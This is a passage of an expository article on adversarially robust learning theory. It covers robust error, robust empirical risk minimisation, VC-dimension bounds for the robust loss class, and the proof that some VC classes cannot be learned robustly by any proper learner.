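# Why adversarially robust learning needs more than empirical risk minimisation

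## What the learner must get right and what the attacker needs

Adversarially robust learning is machine learning for classifiers whose inputs someone may alter on purpose. A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, such as "panda" for a photograph, "spam" for an email or "abnormal" for a medical scan. It can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be easy to fool. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. The second picture is an adversarial example, made by applying a small change to the first that was computed to make the network err.

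The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who constructed such a picture for every image they tried in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the problem back to 2004, when researchers working on spam filters showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a linear classifier and leave the message readable. Interest surged after 2014, and the field now has an official vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from NIST, the US standards agency. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) describes the same problem in speech recognition and in the "jailbreak" prompts that people write for language models. It also notes that stronger attacks broke many of the proposed defences, which is a good reason to want a guarantee.

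A guarantee needs a definition of success and the number of examples a learning algorithm needs to achieve it. Ordinary learning theory has had both for decades, and robust learning theory uses most of the same terms.

### Ordinary learning

In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner receives a training set of m examples. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label, which for simplicity is +1 or −1. The examples come independently from a probability distribution that the learner does not know. The learner outputs a classifier h, and its goal is to make the error of h small. This error is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh example from the same distribution. Errors on the training set matter only as evidence about that probability.

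No learner does well on every conceivable problem, so theorists compare a learner with the best classifier in a family called the hypothesis class. In an example from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), the inputs are medical images and the class is all neural networks of one fixed architecture. The most obvious strategy is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which outputs a member of the class that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

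The standard guarantee comes from a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, a PAC learner must have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set. The failure probability is needed because the training set may be unrepresentative, and the tolerance because even a typical training set will miss some rare inputs. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed for a given ε and δ. The guarantee is called distribution-free because this number must suffice for every distribution.

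This statement is for the realizable setting, where some member of the class is assumed to have zero error. The agnostic setting has no such assumption, and the learner's error need only be within ε of the best member's.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d such that the class can label some set of d points in every possible way. For example, suppose each classifier is an interval [a, b] on a line that gives +1 to points inside it and −1 to points outside. This class has VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can cover both, only the left one, only the right one, or neither, which produces all four labellings. Given three points, no interval can contain the outer two and leave out the middle one. Straight lines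 in the plane, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other, have VC dimension 3.

The reason ERM works is easiest to see in the realizable setting. Call a member of the class bad if its error exceeds ε. The probability that a given bad member labels m random examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the class had N members, the probability that any bad one did so would be at most N times as large. That bound is useless for an infinite class, but only the pattern of labels on the sampled points matters, and a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d patterns on m points once m is at least d. For example, ten points on a line have 1,024 possible labellings, of which intervals produce 56. The number of patterns grows like a power of m while the probability that a bad member fits the data falls exponentially, so with enough data, probably no bad member fits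 all of it. (The full proof compares the training set with a second sample of the same size, which is why 2m appears in the formula below.) A closely related argument covers the agnostic setting, where enough data makes the training error of every member of the class close to its true error simultaneously. This is called uniform convergence.

Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, states a version with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the class that fits the whole training set has error at most

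2(d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)) / m.

For lines in the plane and δ = 0.01, a thousand examples bring this down to about 8 per cent and ten thousand to about 1 per cent, whatever the distribution of the points.

ERM is also close to optimal in the number of examples it needs. In the realizable setting, as Ben-David and colleagues set out, it needs on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, while any learner in general needs at least the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The two bounds differ by a factor of log(1/ε), which is about 4.6 when ε is 1 per cent. In the agnostic setting, ERM attains the optimal order, (d + log(1/δ))/ε². A finite VC dimension d is also necessary for PAC learning by any method.

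ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it must output a member of the class. An improper learner may output any predictor, such as a majority vote over several members, which need not itself be a member. In ordinary learning the distinction affects only the factor of log(1/ε), which improper learners can remove and proper ones in general cannot. In robust learning, some problems can be solved only by improper learners.

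### Robust error and robust training

In adversarially robust learning, the training examples are clean and drawn at random, and the attacker acts only at test time. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, stress this point to distinguish their subject from the study of attackers who corrupt the training set. At test time, the attacker may replace the input x with any member of the perturbation set U(x), which contains every altered version of x that the rules permit. For images, the usual choice is every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some small amount. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, also mentions small stickers on traffic signs. The general definition requires only that U(x) not be empty, and in the basic model the learner knows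 what U(x) is.

The robust error of a classifier h is the probability that a random example has at least one permitted perturbation that h labels wrongly:

R(h) = E[ sup over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y} ].

The indicator 1{h(z) ≠ y} equals 1 if h mislabels z and 0 otherwise. The supremum over z is 1 if h mislabels any z in U(x), and such a z is a witness to the error. E averages over random examples. If U(x) contains only x, robust error is the same as ordinary error, so a theorem that covers every possible perturbation set must require at least as many examples as ordinary learning.

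The formula compares h(z) with y, the label of the original input, so it assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label. This is reasonable for invisible changes to a photograph, but not when U(x) is large enough to let an attacker repaint the whole image and turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) distinguishes this definition, which is more common, from one that compares h(z) with the correct label of z. The two definitions agree whenever no permitted change alters the correct label.

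Robust ERM applies ERM to robust error, outputting a member of the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training set. A training example counts as correct only if the classifier labels every permitted version of it correctly. The robust version of the realizable setting requires some member of the class to have zero robust error.

Nobody can carry out robust ERM exactly for a neural network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the task as choosing network parameters to minimise the maximum error an attack can cause, then approximated both the minimisation and the maximisation. Their method replaces the count of errors with a smooth loss. For each training input, it takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving back into U(x) whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the parameters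 to lower the loss at the altered input, and repeats. This is called adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already tried a quicker version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The search for an attack may miss the most damaging perturbation, so a network that resists every attack found during training may still have robust errors on the training set. Adversarial training is therefore a heuristic for robust ERM, and theorems about robust ERM do not automatically apply to it.

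### One mistake is enough

Under the definition of robust error, a classifier handles an input x correctly only if it is right on all of U(x), so the attacker needs just one member of U(x) on which it is wrong. The ε in the PAC guarantee allows the classifier to fail on a small fraction of inputs x, but a single error in U(x) still counts as a failure on x.

Some arithmetic shows how much the difference can matter. Let the inputs be strings of 100 bits, and let the attacker flip up to five of them. The number of permitted versions of a string, counting the string itself, is

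1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 + 75,287,520 = 79,375,496.

A classifier that mislabels one string in a million, judged against each string's own correct label, is excellent by ordinary standards. If its errors are spread evenly, about 79 of them lie within five flips of any given input. If they are scattered at random, the chance that a particular input has none within five flips is less than one in 10^34. The classifier's robust error is therefore practically 100 per cent, even though its ordinary error is only 0.0001 per cent.

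A spot check of 10,000 random versions of an input would have only about a 1 per cent chance of hitting one of the 79 bad ones. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same thing in a real network, a small one that recognised handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64 per cent. It misclassified every image altered specifically to fool it, with an average distortion of 0.058 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5 per cent. Robustness to random disturbance is therefore poor evidence of robustness to an attacker, who does not pick at random.

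In the example with the bits, the robust error at five flips is nearly 100 per cent because the errors are spread evenly. Suppose instead that the classifier errs on exactly the strings with 26 ones or fewer. These make up about 0.8 in a million of all strings, so the ordinary error is slightly lower than before. Five flips now help the attacker only on strings with at most 31 ones, roughly one string in 11,000. The robust error falls to less than 0.01 per cent, although the number of permitted versions is the same and the ordinary error has hardly changed. An attacker with enough flips can still defeat a classifier whose errors are clustered. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) proves that for uniformly random strings of n bits, and any classifier with ordinary error μ, at most √(−n ln μ / 2) flips are enough to raise the error to one half. With n = 100 and μ at one in a million, this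 is about 26 flips.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the attacker may change each number by up to 8 levels in either direction, each has 17 possible values, and the image has about 17^3072 versions, or roughly 10^3780. (The number is lower for images with very dark or very bright pixels, whose values have less room to move.) A classifier that was wrong on only one image in 10^3000, with its errors spread evenly, would still misclassify about 10^780 versions of each image.

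Robust learning may still be possible, and without vastly more data than ordinary learning. Some sample bounds grow with the number of perturbations, but that number alone does not decide whether a class is learnable, and a class can be easy to learn robustly even when U(x) is infinite. The order in which the learner and the attacker move matters more.

### The attacker moves second

The formula for robust error takes the supremum over z with h fixed, so the attacker may study the finished classifier and choose z accordingly. Real attackers also work in this order. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers in 2005 moved their messages into attached images to get past filters that analysed text. The filter designers then began to extract text from suspect images, and the spammers responded by adding noise to the images.

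Suppose the attacker must commit, before training, to a rule φ that maps each input x to a single point φ(x) in U(x). Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, shows that learning against this attacker is no harder than ordinary learning. A classifier h errs on x under φ exactly when it mislabels φ(x). To produce every possible pattern of errors on k examples, the class would have to label the points φ(x₁), …, φ(x_k) in every possible way, which it cannot do when k exceeds its VC dimension d. The family of possible mistakes therefore has VC dimension at most d, however large U(x) is.

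Robust ERM works against such an attacker without access to φ. In the realizable setting, the predictor it outputs correctly classifies every permitted version of every training input x, including φ(x). The classical bound therefore applies unchanged, and the learner needs no more examples when the attacker has 17^3072 options than when it has one.

Against an attacker who commits to a rule first, it is enough that for every rule φ, with probability 1 − δ over the training set, the error under φ is at most ε. Against an attacker who chooses a rule after seeing the classifier, robust learning requires a stronger guarantee, that with probability 1 − δ over the training set, the error under φ is at most ε for every rule φ at once. The weaker guarantee allows each rule its own small collection of training sets on which the error exceeds ε, and there can be so many rules that these collections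 together include every training set. In that case, an attacker who has seen the classifier can always find a rule that pushes its error above ε, even though any rule chosen in advance would almost certainly have failed.

Whether this happens depends on how much the attacker's best choice changes with the classifier. For some classes it does not change at all. Consider thresholds on a line, where h gives +1 to every number from t upwards and −1 to the rest, and the attacker may shift x by any amount up to γ. There are infinitely many permitted versions of x, but the best attack is x − γ if the correct label is +1 and x + γ if it is −1, whatever t is, so the attacker gains nothing from seeing t first. Robust ERM is then ordinary ERM with every training point moved by γ towards the other label's side, and it needs no more examples than ordinary ERM does without an attacker.

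With intervals, the order of moves starts to matter. To attack an input x labelled −1, the attacker needs a point of U(x) that lies inside [a, b]. A short interval can fit anywhere between x − γ and x + γ, so an attacker who has not seen it does not know which point to choose. The inputs open to this attack still form an interval, from a − γ to b + γ, so the family of possible robust errors stays about as simple as the original class. For other classes, the family can be far richer than the class if the classifiers make their mistakes at unrelated points inside the perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues found that robust ERM can then fail even when the VC dimension is 1.

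## When minimising robust error on the training set is enough

Robust ERM is the simplest candidate for a robust learner, and for many classes its guarantee is as good as that of ordinary ERM. A designer should check whether this is true of their class before considering anything more elaborate, by examining the variety of robust errors that members of the class can make.

### Uniform convergence and the robust loss class

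Let R_S(h) be the fraction of training examples on which h makes a robust error. The difference between R(h) and R_S(h) is the robust generalisation gap. Suppose the training set is so large that this gap is at most ε/2 for every member of the class simultaneously, which is uniform convergence applied to robust error. If ĥ is the output of robust ERM and h* is the best member of the class, then

R(ĥ) ≤ R_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε.

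The outer steps use the small gap, and the middle one holds because no member has a lower R_S than ĥ.

The gap has to be small for all members because nobody knows in advance which one robust ERM will output. The guarantee therefore also covers a heuristic such as adversarial training, provided that its output belongs to the class. If that output has a robust error of 7 per cent on the training set, its robust error on new data is at most 7 per cent plus ε/2, even if another member of the class does better. The 7 per cent is hard to establish, however, because an attack that searches only part of U(x) can miss errors.

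To find out when the gap is small, we use the robust loss class, which contains a function ℓ_h on labelled examples for each member h of the hypothesis class. The value ℓ_h(x, y) is 1 if h mislabels some z in U(x) and 0 otherwise. Let D be the VC dimension of the robust loss class, which is the size of the largest set of labelled examples such that, for every subset, some h makes robust errors on exactly the examples in that subset. Without an attacker, D equals d, because ℓ_h(x, y) is then 1 exactly when h(x) differs from y.

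The classical argument for ERM applies to any family of functions with values 0 and 1, including the robust loss class. In the realizable setting, we can treat each pair (x, y) as an input whose correct label is 0. A classifier with no robust errors on the training set then corresponds to a function that fits all the data. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier has robust error within Høgsgaard's bound for ordinary error, with D in place of d. The same substitution in the ordinary sample bounds shows that robust ERM needs on the order of (D log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (D + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. Montasser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that every earlier approach they knew of for guaranteeing robust generalisation relied on uniform convergence.

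It is therefore necessary to check whether D is finite and how large it is. The VC dimension of the hypothesis class is not a safe substitute, since a class of VC dimension 1 can have a robust loss class of unbounded dimension. D can also be small when the VC dimension is infinite. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, which has infinite VC dimension, with an attacker who may replace any input with any other. Any classifier that gives different labels to different inputs makes a robust error on every example, so only the two constant classifiers are worth considering. The robust loss class has three functions, and D is 1. In the realizable setting, a single example is enough to show which constant is right.

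### Classes with a simple geometry

For some classes, the examples with a robust error are easy to describe. With intervals [a, b] and shifts of up to γ, the inputs labelled −1 that have a robust error are, as before, those in [a − γ, b + γ]. An example labelled +1 is robustly correct when x lies in [a + γ, b − γ], which is also an interval. Since intervals have VC dimension 2, a set on which every pattern of robust errors occurs can have at most two examples with each label, so D is at most 4. The same method works for other classes, by bounding the dimension for each label separately and adding the two bounds.

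Halfspaces are the most important case. A halfspace classifier on inputs of n numbers outputs +1 where w·x + b is positive and −1 elsewhere, and the class has VC dimension n + 1. Suppose the attacker can add any vector of length at most γ in some chosen norm. Splitting by label gives D ≤ 2(n + 1), because moving a halfspace's boundary by a fixed amount produces another halfspace. In 2018, Daniel Cullina, Arjun Bhagoji and Prateek Mittal settled an open question by proving that D is exactly n + 1, the same as without an attacker.

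The reason is that the attacker can lower the classifier's margin by the same amount at every point. The margin on (x, y) is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The best attack pushes x straight towards the boundary and lowers the margin by an amount q that depends only on w and γ. For example, if the attacker may change each coordinate by up to γ, q is γ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Leaving aside ties, the classifier is robustly correct exactly when its margin exceeds q.

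Now take any n + 2 examples. The vectors yᵢ(xᵢ, 1) have only n + 1 coordinates, so some combination of them with coefficients cᵢ, not all zero, adds up to zero. It follows that Σ cᵢMᵢ = 0 for every halfspace, where Mᵢ is its margin on example i. If the coefficients have a negative sum, reverse all their signs, so that Σ cᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one coefficient is positive. Suppose some halfspace were robustly correct on the examples with positive coefficients and made robust errors on those with negative ones. Its margins would be above q on the former and at most q on the latter, which gives

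Σ cᵢMᵢ > q Σ cᵢ ≥ 0.

This contradicts Σ cᵢMᵢ = 0. At least one pattern of robust errors is therefore impossible on any n + 2 examples, so D ≤ n + 1. To show D ≥ n + 1, take n + 1 points in general position, spread far apart compared with γ. Halfspaces can label these points in every possible way such that the attacker cannot move any point across the boundary, so every pattern of robust errors occurs.

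For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072. If the attacker can change each number by up to 8 levels, and we ignore the limits at pure black and pure white, the worst perturbation for a halfspace moves every number by the full 8 levels, up or down. The proof therefore applies even though pixel values are whole numbers, and D is at most 3,073. In the realizable setting, Høgsgaard's formula then gives about 8.5 million images for a robust error of 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The formula gives the same figure for ordinary ERM with no attacker. The result concerns only the number of examples, so if every halfspace has a high robust error on these images, the one that robust ERM outputs will too.

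### Finitely many perturbations

Where the geometry is less helpful, a designer can count. Suppose that U(x) has at most k members for every x, and take m examples on which every pattern of robust errors occurs. Their perturbation sets contain at most km points between them. A class of VC dimension d can label km points in at most (ekm/d)^d ways, provided km is at least d, and each labelling determines which of the m examples suffer a robust error. The number of error patterns is therefore no larger than the number of labellings:

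2^m ≤ (ekm/d)^d, or equivalently m/d ≤ log₂ k + log₂(m/d) + log₂ e.

Since log₂(m/d) grows much more slowly than m/d, the log₂ k term dominates when k is large, and D is O(d log k) for all k ≥ 2. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) uses the same counting argument with a looser bound on the number of labellings and gets O(d log(dk)).

For strings of 100 bits with up to five flips, k is 79,375,496 and log₂ k is about 26. Solving the inequality gives D < 33d. For the images, k is 17^3072 and log₂ k is about 12,600, and the extra terms add only about 15. Ignoring constants, the attacker multiplies the sample size by these factors. The factor grows only linearly with the number of pixel values, even though the number of perturbations grows exponentially.

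The factor log₂ k also cannot exceed the number of bits that encode an input. Each of these images takes 24,576 bits, so even an attacker who could substitute any image would raise the factor only from about 12,600 to about 24,600.

A factor of 12,600 is still very large in practice, and the counting bound can be very loose. For halfspaces on these images, it limits D to about 39 million, while the geometric argument limits it to 3,073. Even with k = 1, when D equals d, counting gives only D ≤ 3.05d.

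Reducing the dependence on k to a logarithm took several years. An early analysis by Feige, Mansour and Schapire required on the order of log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴ examples, where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class, so it did not cover infinite classes. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) extended the theory to infinite classes in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*. The bound in their conference version grew like dk log k, which for the bit strings means a factor of about 2.1 billion instead of 26. Montasser and colleagues then reduced the dependence to roughly log k, but with an improper learner, and they did not know whether robust ERM could match it. Attias and colleagues showed that it can by bounding the dimension of the robust loss class as above. Robust ERM needs on the order of (d log k · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and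 (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one.

These bounds are for a learner that outputs a single member of the class. A system might instead keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each input. Its loss on x is then the largest fraction of them that any one perturbation fools. Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, compares this loss with the robust error of a majority vote over the same classifiers. If every perturbation fools fewer than half of them, the vote is robustly correct, but the random choice may still fail almost half the time. Uniform convergence still gives a bound of roughly kd/ε² for the random choice. Another method reduces k to log k but increases the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴, and Attias left open whether d log k/ε² is achievable.

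When k is infinite, the counting argument gives no bound. A single example's perturbation set then contains infinitely many points, which a class of finite VC dimension may label in infinitely many ways. Rounding the inputs makes k finite, but the bound then depends on how finely they are rounded. If a computer stores each of the 3,072 pixel values as a 32-bit number, log₂ k could be as high as 98,304, and a finer format would raise it further without changing the problem in any way that matters to a user.

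Sharper analysis cannot remove the logarithm from the general bound either. Robust ERM is a proper learner, and Montasser and colleagues point out that proper learners sometimes need at least a factor of log k, whatever the VC dimension. Montasser later proved that a majority vote over several robust ERMs avoids this factor.

### Making the check

To check whether robust ERM is enough for a given class, one can first ask how the worst perturbation depends on the classifier. If it is the same for every classifier in the class, as with thresholds on a line, robust ERM is ordinary ERM on shifted data. If the attack lowers a margin by an amount that does not depend on x, as with halfspaces, the proof above may apply. Otherwise, one can work out the set of inputs on which each classifier makes a robust error, separately for each label, and check whether these sets form a family whose VC dimension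 is known. Cullina and his co-authors proved that D can be larger or smaller than d, depending on the class and the attacker, so a result for one perturbation set may not hold for another.

If none of this works, one can count only the perturbations that can affect the outcome. For example, if the attacker may change n numbers by a total of at most γ, U(x) is infinite, but it is a solid with 2n corners. A halfspace that misclassifies any point in the solid also misclassifies a corner, so the bound holds with k = 2n. For thresholds, the two end points of U(x) are enough.

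The next step is to put D, or the best available upper bound on it, into the sample bound and compare the result with the number of available examples. A finite D is of little practical use if the bound requires a hundred billion images. The main concern is classes whose members can err at unrelated points inside the same perturbation set, especially when that set is infinite.

Failing to find a bound on D does not prove that D is infinite. An infinite D rules out distribution-free uniform convergence, because however large the training set, there is some distribution on which R_S(h) is likely to be misleading for at least one member of the class. That distribution may look nothing like the designer's data. The problem may also still be learnable, since uniform convergence is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Montasser and colleagues showed that an improper learner can succeed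 without it.

A designer can also test the finished classifier on examples not used in training, whatever the value of D. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 26,500 such examples are enough to estimate its robust error to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence. This still requires determining, for each example x, whether U(x) contains a witness.

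## Why some problems defeat every learner that must choose from the given class

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that no method of choosing a member of the class works in general. They built a class of VC dimension 1 and a perturbation set for which every such method, called a proper learner, fails however many examples it gets, even though some member of the class has zero robust error. The proof uses only elementary counting, and its smallest case involves three inputs.

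### Three inputs and three classifiers

Suppose the inputs are numbers and the attacker can shift any number by up to 1. Only three inputs occur in the data, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 20, and the correct label of each is +1. Their perturbation sets do not overlap, and they contain the points z₁ = 0.5, z₂ = 10.5 and z₃ = 20.5 respectively. The class has three members, h₁, h₂ and h₃, where h_j labels z_j as −1 and every other number as +1.

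This class is very simple. Each classifier labels only one number −1, so none can label two numbers −1 together, and the VC dimension is 1. Without an attacker, there is nothing to learn, because all three classifiers label 0, 10 and 20 correctly. With an attacker, h₁ is robust on x₂ and x₃ but not on x₁, because shifting 0 to 0.5 changes its prediction.

Now suppose that one of the three classifiers is the target, and that the data come with equal probability from the two inputs on which the target is robust. The target then has zero robust error. The learner knows the whole set-up except which classifier is the target. These are the robust errors in each case:

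| Target | Inputs in the data | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₂, x₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| h₂ | x₁, x₃ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| h₃ | x₁, x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that sees only one example, say x₁, can discard h₁, but it cannot tell whether the other input in the data is x₂ or x₃, so h₂ and h₃ look equally good. If the target was picked at random, either choice has robust error 0 half the time and 1/2 the other half, for an average of 1/4. Choosing h₁ would be worse. So no proper learner can average less than 1/4 over the three targets, and for at least one target its expected robust error is 1/4 or more.

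A majority vote of all three classifiers gives +1 to every number. At z₁ only h₁ votes −1, so the other two outvote it, and the same happens at z₂ and z₃. The vote therefore has zero robust error for every target, without using any data. But a proper learner cannot output it, because every member of the class gives −1 somewhere and so the vote is not in the class.

The proper learner would succeed here with more data. Seeing both inputs is enough to identify the target, and the chance that ten examples all show the same input is only 1 in 512. A counterexample that still works with more data needs more inputs, and classifiers that fail on many more combinations of them.

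### Every pattern of robust errors at VC dimension 1

Montasser and colleagues start with m inputs x_i, all with correct label +1 and with disjoint perturbation sets U(x_i). For every string b of m bits, they define a classifier h_b. For each i where the i-th bit of b is 1, they pick a point in U(x_i), other than x_i itself, that no other classifier uses. The classifier h_b gives −1 to these private points and +1 to everything else, so it makes a robust error on x_i exactly when the i-th bit of b is 1. With m = 2, for instance, h₁₀ has a private point in U(x₁), h₀₁ has one in U(x₂), and h₁₁ has one in each set, different from those of h₁₀ and h₀₁.

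The VC dimension is still at most 1, because no pair of points can receive all four labellings. If one of the points is not a private point, it always gets +1. If both belong to the same classifier, they always get the same label. If they belong to different classifiers, they never both get −1.

Yet all 2^m patterns of robust errors occur on the m examples, so the dimension D of the robust loss class is at least m. The VC dimension limits how a class can label any fixed set of points, but not how many different points in U(x) its classifiers can get wrong, and a classifier makes a robust error on x if it gets even one of those points wrong.

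Half of the strings have a 1 in any given position, so each perturbation set must contain 2^(m−1) private points. If the perturbation sets have size k, then D is at least about log₂ k. The counting bound D = O(d log k) is therefore tight up to a constant factor when d = 1, and any upper bound on D must depend on k.

A large D prevents uniform convergence, but learning is still possible because the class contains the classifier whose string is all zeros. That classifier has no private points and makes no robust errors, so a proper learner can output it every time.

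### Defeating any fixed number of examples

To remove that easy answer, Montasser and colleagues start with 3m inputs instead of m and keep only the classifiers whose string has exactly m ones. Each of these classifiers is robust on 2m inputs and not robust on the other m. The learner gets m examples drawn uniformly from the 2m inputs on which the target is robust. Setting m = 1 gives the three-input problem above.

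Suppose the m examples contain s different inputs, where s is less than m if any inputs repeat. If the target was picked at random, then given these examples, the target's m failures are equally likely to be any m of the 3m − s unseen inputs. Each unseen input is therefore in the data distribution with probability (2m − s)/(3m − s).

Whatever member the learner outputs will fail on m inputs, and each failure adds 1/(2m) to the robust error if that input is in the distribution. A failure on an input from the training set is sure to count, so the best the learner can do is choose a member that fails only on unseen inputs. Its expected robust error is then

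m × (2m − s)/(3m − s) × 1/(2m) = (2m − s)/(2(3m − s)) ≥ 1/4,

with equality when s = m. This is an average over targets, so at least one target gives the learner an expected robust error of 1/4 or more. (The published proof splits up this calculation in a way that is exact only when the m examples are all different. Counting distinct inputs covers the repeats and leads to the same bound.)

A PAC guarantee allows large errors with probability δ, so the proof must show that the average of 1/4 does not come only from rare large errors. Let p be the probability that the robust error exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1, so its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. So after m examples, the robust error of the learner's output exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which proves the lemma.

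With m = 10, there are 30 inputs and 30,045,015 classifiers, and each perturbation set contains about ten million private points. A proper learner with ten examples does badly, but a majority vote over any three different classifiers from the class has zero robust error, because no two of them share a private point.

The construction also explains why proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k. Each perturbation set needs fewer than 2^(3m) points, so an attacker with k options per input can defeat a proper learner that has about (log₂ k)/3 examples.

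### One class for every sample size

For any single m, a learner with enough data still succeeds. With m = 10, it can identify the target once it has seen all 20 inputs in the distribution, which takes about 72 examples on average. To get a class for which no sample size is enough, Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on into a single class.

Each m gets its own set of classifiers and its own group of 3m inputs, far enough from the other groups that no perturbation sets overlap. Every classifier also labels the inputs of all other groups −1, so it fails on all of them. Otherwise, a classifier built for one group would label every perturbation in the other groups correctly, and a learner facing group 10 could succeed by outputting a classifier built for group 11.

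The adjustment creates new combinations of labels, so the VC dimension needs another check. A point that is neither one of the inputs nor a private point always gets +1 and can be ignored. Every other pair of points is still missing a labelling:

| Pair of points | Labelling that never occurs |
|---|---|
| Two private points of the same classifier | Different labels |
| Two private points of different classifiers | Both −1 |
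| Two inputs from the same group | Different labels |
| Two inputs from different groups | Both +1 |
| An input and a private point from the same group | Both −1 |
| An input and a private point from different groups | +1 on the input, −1 on the private point |

For example, the last row holds because only one classifier labels the private point −1. That classifier is in a different group from the input, so it also labels the input −1.

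The theorem follows from the lemma. For any proper learner and any sample size m, some distribution on the inputs of group m has a target with zero robust error, yet leaves the learner with robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The learner can't avoid this by choosing a classifier from another group, because that classifier would have robust error 1. So no proper learner can meet a guarantee with ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.1 at any sample size.

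The bad distribution depends on m, and for any one of these distributions, robust ERM does find the target given enough data. But no sample size fixed in advance works for all of them, and a distribution-free guarantee requires such a sample size.

The perturbation sets also have to grow without limit from group to group, because if every U(x) had at most k members, D would be finite and robust ERM would work. Montasser and colleagues used balls of a fixed radius in ordinary space, which contain infinitely many points and so are large enough for every group.

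### What the theorem rules out

The only fact the proof uses about the learner is that its output belongs to the class, so it covers far more than robust ERM. A designer might replace the count of robust errors with a smooth surrogate loss, as adversarial training does, add a regularisation term that penalises complicated classifiers, or break ties in some clever way. These changes affect which classifier the learner outputs, but that classifier still belongs to the class. Montasser therefore describes the result as a limit on minimising the robust training error "or any surrogate thereof".

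Randomness does not help either, because the averaging over targets works for each outcome of the learner's coin flips. More computing power does not help, since the proof already holds for a learner that can run any computation and knows both the class and U(x) in full. Held-out data can reveal a failure, but the m examples in the theorem include any that the learner sets aside for choosing between candidates.

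A learner can avoid this limit either by combining several members of the class, as the vote does, or by searching a larger class than the one it has to compete with. In neural networks these can be the same, because three networks and a majority vote can be written as one larger network. Whether a learner is proper depends on the class it competes with, so the theorem for a small class does not apply to someone who trains a large architecture and only aims to do as well as the best small one. They would still need a reason to believe that training the large architecture generalises.

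### Why ordinary learning has no such gap

Ordinary ERM is close to optimal because a class with low VC dimension can produce only a few patterns of error. A class of VC dimension 1 can label 30 fixed points in at most 31 ways. In the problem with m = 10, the class also has VC dimension 1, but its members produce 30,045,015 patterns of robust errors on the 30 inputs.

Without an attacker, the same construction would need classifiers that err on the inputs themselves, in every combination of m out of 3m. Such a class can label any m of the inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension is m and, by standard theory, learning it already requires a number of examples proportional to m. In the robust version, private points allow the same variety of errors in a class of VC dimension 1.

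The construction also needs an attacker who chooses perturbations after seeing the classifier. If the attacker had to fix one perturbation of each input in advance, each perturbation could hit the private point of at most one classifier, so there would be at most 31 patterns of error on the 30 inputs.

A weak form of the trap exists in ordinary learning. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, use it to show that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid the extra factor of log(1/ε) in ordinary ERM's sample bound. Take 51 inputs and 51 classifiers, each wrong on a different input. The input that the target gets wrong has probability zero, and each of the other 50 has probability 2 per cent. Every classifier except the target then has an error of 2 per cent, so a proper learner must find the target to get an error of at most 1 per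 cent. To be certain of the target, it must see all 50 of the other inputs, which takes about 225 examples on average. With n inputs in place of 50, the average is about n ln n, so being proper adds only a logarithmic factor.

An unlimited gap was already known, though not with two labels. According to Bousquet and colleagues, Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2014 that some classes with infinitely many possible labels are learnable in the ordinary sense but not by any proper learner.

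### The objection that the class is contrived

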